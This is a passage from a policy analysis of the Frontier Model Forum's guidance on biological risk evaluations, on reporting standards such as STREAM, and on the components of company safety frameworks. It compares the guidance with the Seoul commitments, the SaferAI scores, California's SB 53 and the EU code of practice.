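At the end of the taxonomy, the Forum promised to map specific threat models onto it, to show which dangers lacked a suitable test. It is unclear whether the Forum ever published this map. Its next biological taxonomy, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), instead classifies safeguards by function, such as removing dangerous material from training data or controlling who may use a model, and by whether they apply to the model, the system or society. The 2026 brief discusses expert and non-expert attackers,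 but does not match them to tests. The Forum advises against publishing fully specified threat models, which may explain why these later documents do not match threats to tests.

Shanghai AI Lab adopted the Forum's six stages for its own tests, citing the brief alongside another source. It combined them with four types of attacker from other research, ranging from novices to groups with hundreds of researchers. The lab linked its troubleshooting tests mainly to the build stage and its tests of hazardous knowledge to ideation and design. This left acquisition, release and amplification without their own tests, the kind of gap the Forum's map was meant to reveal. The lab did not use the Forum's four domains. The updated version of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five risk areas, which no longer include biology.

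Ackerman and colleagues quoted the Forum's definition of a benchmark but did not use the Forum's domains or stages. They built their own scheme for bacterial threats, with nine categories and 27 elements, with help from ten biosecurity experts. The experts identified 117 tasks within the scheme, and a larger group wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask.

Ackerman and colleagues' reasons for starting again also apply to the Forum's taxonomy. They argued that a test's overall score can mislead if its questions aren't grouped by task. A model might fail 75% of the questions, but the 25% it answers correctly could provide fairly complete instructions for one task. They also wanted to distinguish attackers by skill and to include non-biological problems, such as avoiding discovery. The Forum's stages include some non-biological help, but there is no separate stage for deciding to attack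 or choosing a target. Ackerman and colleagues also avoided the usual term "biothreat chain" because real plots can take different routes and return to earlier steps.

### The STREAM reporting standard

Many companies published results of biological tests without enough detail for outsiders to interpret them. To address this, McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and, in August 2025, proposed STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its design and grading, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with humans or another baseline, and the interpretation. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The first version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, and it measures only the quality of reporting, so a company could score well by describing a bad test thoroughly.

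STREAM refers readers to the Forum's brief for a taxonomy of methods, but its criteria do not depend on the Forum's categories. In one place it also cites the brief for the argument that a single dangerous answer could do serious harm, but the brief does not make that argument.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports published between April and June 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The best results for a single test were 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. No company said in its report, in concrete terms, what results would have changed its conclusion about risk.

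Some omissions greatly affected how alarming the results looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. One of these comparisons is imperfect because the humans took a harder version of the test. The three companies were among the most open at the time, and some others published too little for Reed and colleagues to assess.

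### What to publish and what to withhold

The Forum had given its own advice on reporting in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* goes further than the compromise of July 2024, which was to publish some test questions and hide the rest. It divides information about a test into three tiers:

- *Public:* the research question, general method, type of participants, models tested, main findings and limitations.
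- *Trusted networks*, such as government agencies and other developers: full threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of the results.
- *Private:* specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets. Companies may share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

The Forum recommended that public reports on benchmarks include one example question, with any hazardous details removed. The three companies that Reed and colleagues studied all belong to the Forum and published their reports within about four months of this advice, but none included an example. Reed and colleagues suggested that the companies may have worried about revealing sensitive information, but noted that OpenAI had safely published a redacted question in its early-warning study.

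The Forum and STREAM disagree on other details. STREAM calls for testers to report publicly how they drew out a model's abilities, because a low score means little if they did not try hard. The Forum assigned these details to trusted networks, noting that many experts wanted them public but that there was not enough agreement. It also said that detailed methods for uplift studies should stay within those networks or remain private, whereas STREAM asks researchers to disclose as much about the design as they safely can.

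The Forum's tiers also depend on a test's results. If a model proves dangerous, a company may publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts told the Forum that companies should reveal more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check such claims and the details are less likely to help an attacker. This is sensible, but readers cannot tell whether a company has withheld information for safety or to avoid embarrassment. STREAM lets companies leave out sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and publicly vouches for the missing evidence. The Forum's tiers allow companies to share these details with governments and researchers, but do not require anyone to confirm publicly what they saw.

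## What did the Forum say a company's safety framework should contain?

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of 8 November 2024, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, divides a safety framework into five parts: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. It draws on the Seoul commitments, frameworks that some members had already published, and expert advice. The Forum called the result a preliminary consensus among its members and accepted that other approaches might also meet the commitments.

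### The five components and the Seoul commitments

The companies made eight numbered commitments in Seoul. The Forum's footnotes match them to the components as follows.

| Component | What the company should write down | Matching Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which severe risks it looks for, and how it will get an accurate picture of them | I: assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment |
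| Capability and risk thresholds | When a model needs stronger safeguards, when its risk becomes unacceptable, and why the company drew the lines there | II: set and explain thresholds for intolerable risk, and check whether a model has crossed them |
| Capability and risk assessment | Which tests it will run, when and how often | I and II |
| Risk mitigation | The safeguards for each threshold, what happens if they fall short, and how it will keep checking them | III: explain how it will choose and apply safeguards; IV: say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; V: keep improving its methods |
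| Risk governance | How it will make sure staff follow the framework, who oversees this, and how it will update the framework | VI: keep the promises and assign roles and resources; VII: be open with the public and share sensitive details with trusted bodies; VIII: explain what part outsiders play |

### One model from threat to decision

Suppose a company is building a model that is unusually good at writing software. Under risk identification, the company describes a criminal with basic computer skills who wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. Today, this person would have to hire experienced hackers.

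The company then sets a threshold. It will treat the risk as unacceptable if beginners using the model can break into at least five of 20 simulated hospital networks. It explains that beginners with existing tools manage only one. It also promises to run the test during training and again before release.

Without safeguards, the beginners break into 12 networks, so the model has crossed the threshold. The framework already requires the company to respond to this result by filtering requests for help with break-ins, monitoring customers' accounts and tightening security for the model's weights. With the filters and monitoring on, the beginners still break into six. The framework names an executive to decide what happens next and a board committee to review the decision, and the executive postpones the release.

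### Risks, thresholds and timing

The Forum said frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. It mentioned increasingly autonomous systems only as a possible addition, because there was no broad consensus on further risks. But the three detailed policies that METR compared in *Common Elements* all covered models that copy themselves or automate AI research. Anthropic had set a formal threshold for AI research while it was still studying what to do about cyberattacks. The disagreement may therefore have come from members without published frameworks. By early 2026, Amazon and Microsoft had also included automated AI research or advanced autonomy, which left Meta as the only Forum member that had not, according to a table of company frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

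The Forum described capability thresholds as current best practice but acknowledged that they are a stand-in for risk. In the hospital example, the test measures what beginners can do with the model, but the risk also depends on how many criminals would try, how well real hospitals defend themselves and how much harm an attack would cause. These factors are harder to estimate than a capability is to measure, but the Forum left companies free to use estimates of likelihood or severity instead.

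The Forum's advice on when to repeat assessments is less usable. It suggested, as an example, a new assessment after "every 2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities on relevant dimensions", but gave no unit for measuring capabilities. If a model helps beginners break into 12 of 20 networks, its score can never double, so a 2x rule based on this test would never trigger another assessment. Computing power and elapsed time are easier to track, and Anthropic's framework used both.

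### When safeguards fall short

In Seoul, the companies promised to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve that, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government quoted this promise when it announced the commitments.

The Forum's wording is weaker than the Seoul wording. A company without effective safeguards commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has them. Restriction is only an example of appropriate action, and it may be much less than a halt. The word "public" also leaves out a company's own use of its model, which the Seoul wording does not exclude. The company in the example could postpone its release and still give the model to hundreds of its own engineers. The Forum's summary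 table has another version, a commitment to pause development "or" deployment to the public. Taken literally, this commitment would allow a company to continue training while it delayed the release.

The Forum wrote that all existing frameworks contained such a commitment. At least one was firmer than the Forum's version. METR quotes OpenAI's policy at the time, which allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

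### Where "as appropriate" softens a duty

The Seoul text has qualifications of its own. For example, companies need to consult their home governments on thresholds only "as appropriate", and they can withhold some information that is dangerous or commercially sensitive. The Forum added more:

- **Outside advice.** The signatories agreed that trusted outsiders should have a say in setting thresholds. The Forum asked companies to disclose, "as appropriate", how they had received such advice. (Its footnote places the original sentence in Commitment I, but it is in Commitment II.)
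- **Compliance.** The signatories promised to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources. The Forum said that frameworks "may" list measures for internal compliance "to the extent feasible", and did not mention resources.
- **Changes.** The signatories promised to explain publicly why their approach had changed. The Forum suggested that companies consider noting when they would publish important updates.

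The brief omits some of the Seoul promises. The signatories had agreed to give specific examples of intolerable situations, monitor how close a model was to a threshold, and share details too sensitive for publication with trusted bodies such as governments. These promises still apply, but a company using the brief as a checklist could easily overlook them.

### What a framework includes and how good it is

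METR updated *Common Elements* in November 2024, the same month as the Forum's brief. The paper lists eight elements shared by the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: the threats covered, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting, efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, the timing of tests, accountability, and updates to the policy. The list overlaps with the Forum's, since both drew on the same policies. But METR printed extracts from the policies, so readers can compare how firm the commitments are. It also has a separate heading for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, a topic the Forum's brief does not discuss.

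A company can include every element on either list and still have a bad framework. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to judge quality two months before the Forum's brief. They suggested grades from A to F on seven criteria, supported by 21 more specific questions:

- *Effectiveness:* Is there good reason to think that the framework would keep risk acceptable (credibility), and does it allow for mistakes (robustness)?
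- *Adherence:* Can the company keep its promises (feasibility), is it likely to (compliance), and do the responsible staff have enough resources and independence (empowerment)?
- *Assurance:* Can outsiders understand the promises (transparency), and do they check them (external scrutiny)?

The company in the hospital example can write something under each of the Forum's five headings. It could still get a poor grade for credibility, because it has not shown that five simulated break-ins correspond to an unacceptable danger to real hospitals. It might also lose marks for robustness, because it left no safety margin below the threshold.

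Alaga and colleagues also warned that best practice may not be good enough. They suggested that an ideal framework might rule out training any frontier model until there was an objective way to verify its safety. Developers are unlikely to agree on such a rule. Alaga and colleagues acknowledged that their rubric contains no sample commitments for companies to copy, that its grades depend heavily on judgement, and that all seven criteria count equally.

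A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, had made a similar criticism of the Seoul text. It pointed out that the commitments do not settle where thresholds should be or whether safeguards are sufficient, and warned that people might not notice if a company published a basically meaningless policy. It also expressed regret that the text contained nothing specific on internal use of models or on AI systems that deceive their developers. The Frontier Model Forum's brief does not fill any of these gaps.

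### What companies wrote

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each framework between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with lower scores for vague wording such as "may consider" than for firm promises. The overall score gives equal weight to risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

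Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The other four Forum members also scored at or above the median, with Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20%, and Amazon and Microsoft both at 18%. The members' scores are weak evidence that the Forum's guidance helped, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the brief, and Meta, Amazon and Microsoft scored at the median or only slightly above it.

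Some of the areas where companies scored worst are ones the Forum barely covered. Nine companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control over AI systems, and zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer. But companies also scored poorly on things the Forum had explicitly requested. Seven scored 10% or less on how often they would test their models, and eight scored 25% or less on having a clear policy to halt development if safeguards were inadequate.

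The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately ambitious. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%. The researchers also judged only what companies had written, so a careful company with a vague framework would do worse than a careless one with a detailed framework. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

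Bengio and colleagues were more cautious. They called the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but found their effectiveness uncertain. Most frameworks are recent, there are no standard external audits, and companies publish little that outsiders could use to judge compliance. There is some evidence that frameworks affect decisions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards after tests set off early warnings or could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, though this does not show that the added safeguards were strong enough.

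### How the Forum developed the components

The Forum had promised more detailed guidance, and most of it came in a series of technical reports. The reports from April and June 2025 covered capability assessments, risk categories and thresholds, and safeguards. In February 2026, the Forum applied the framework components to cyber risk and compared its members' thresholds. Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, while Microsoft's "high" level refers to "meaningful uplift" for one with low to medium skill. The Forum conceded that with such wording, developers must judge how much help is too much, and that this makes companies hard to compare. It suggested that agreeing on what "significant" uplift means might be useful, but did not propose a definition.

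The Forum has given governance the least attention. In 2024 it said that future briefs would cover governance in more depth and might describe how companies make staff follow a framework and how outsiders could check. The closest it has come is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming a company's results, testing its claims by different methods, and providing skills or staff the company lacks. The Forum wrote that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes, and that it was describing current practices, not setting standards. The report excludes broader auditing and checks on legal compliance. No title on the Forum's list of publications up to July 2026 is specifically about how a company governs its framework internally.

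This gap is surprising because governance may be the easiest component to improve. The SaferAI researchers found that a company copying its peers' best governance practices would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest difference among the four areas. They suggested companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking or aviation, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not yet exist.

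### Framework duties in law

Two jurisdictions have since imposed legal requirements for safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers the risks of using models internally, which the Forum's wording on restrictions had left out. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

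The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code covers testing, risk assessment, safeguards, security and how a company assigns responsibility internally. By December 2025, all six Forum members except Meta had signed.

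SB 53 and the EU code also cover the reporting of serious incidents, which the 2024 brief does not mention. The Forum published a brief on incident reporting in May 2026. The elements shared by the laws and the 2024 brief, such as risk assessment and safeguards, were already in the Seoul commitments and company policies. Lawmakers could have taken them from there, so the resemblance does not show that the Forum influenced either law.

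The possibility of fines gives companies more reason to use vague wording. A regulator can tell when a company has broken a promise to stop at five simulated break-ins, but has little to enforce if the company promised only "appropriate action". SB 53 may therefore encourage companies to write the kind of framework that the SaferAI researchers scored poorly, unless regulators also set minimum standards for the content.

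### Companies writing their own guidance

The Forum's members helped write guidance on the documents that outsiders use to judge them. They kept some inconvenient recommendations, including that companies justify their thresholds, plan their tests in advance and restrict models without adequate safeguards. But they made much of governance optional and left autonomy out of the core risks, although some members had already gone further on both. The need for six competitors to agree could explain this without any bad faith. METR also built its list from company policies, but it did not need the companies to agree on the wording.

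The Frontier Model Forum has a better claim to have developed the detail of safety frameworks than to have pioneered them, although Meserole wrote in its *Annual Report* (2025) that it had "played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, the month before the Forum announced Meserole's appointment, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Forum had issued any guidance on the subject. Alaga and colleagues credit METR with a crucial role in making the idea popular.

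There is a stronger case for the Forum as a channel through which rivals may share information they would not publish. The members' information-sharing agreement of March 2025 covers weaknesses in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities. Some members have written this role into their frameworks. Anthropic undertakes to share information about worrying capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with organisations such as the Forum, and Amazon uses the Forum to exchange information about threats and responses. An industry body suits this work because competitors have to trust it with their secrets, but that closeness also makes it a poor judge of whether their frameworks are strict enough.
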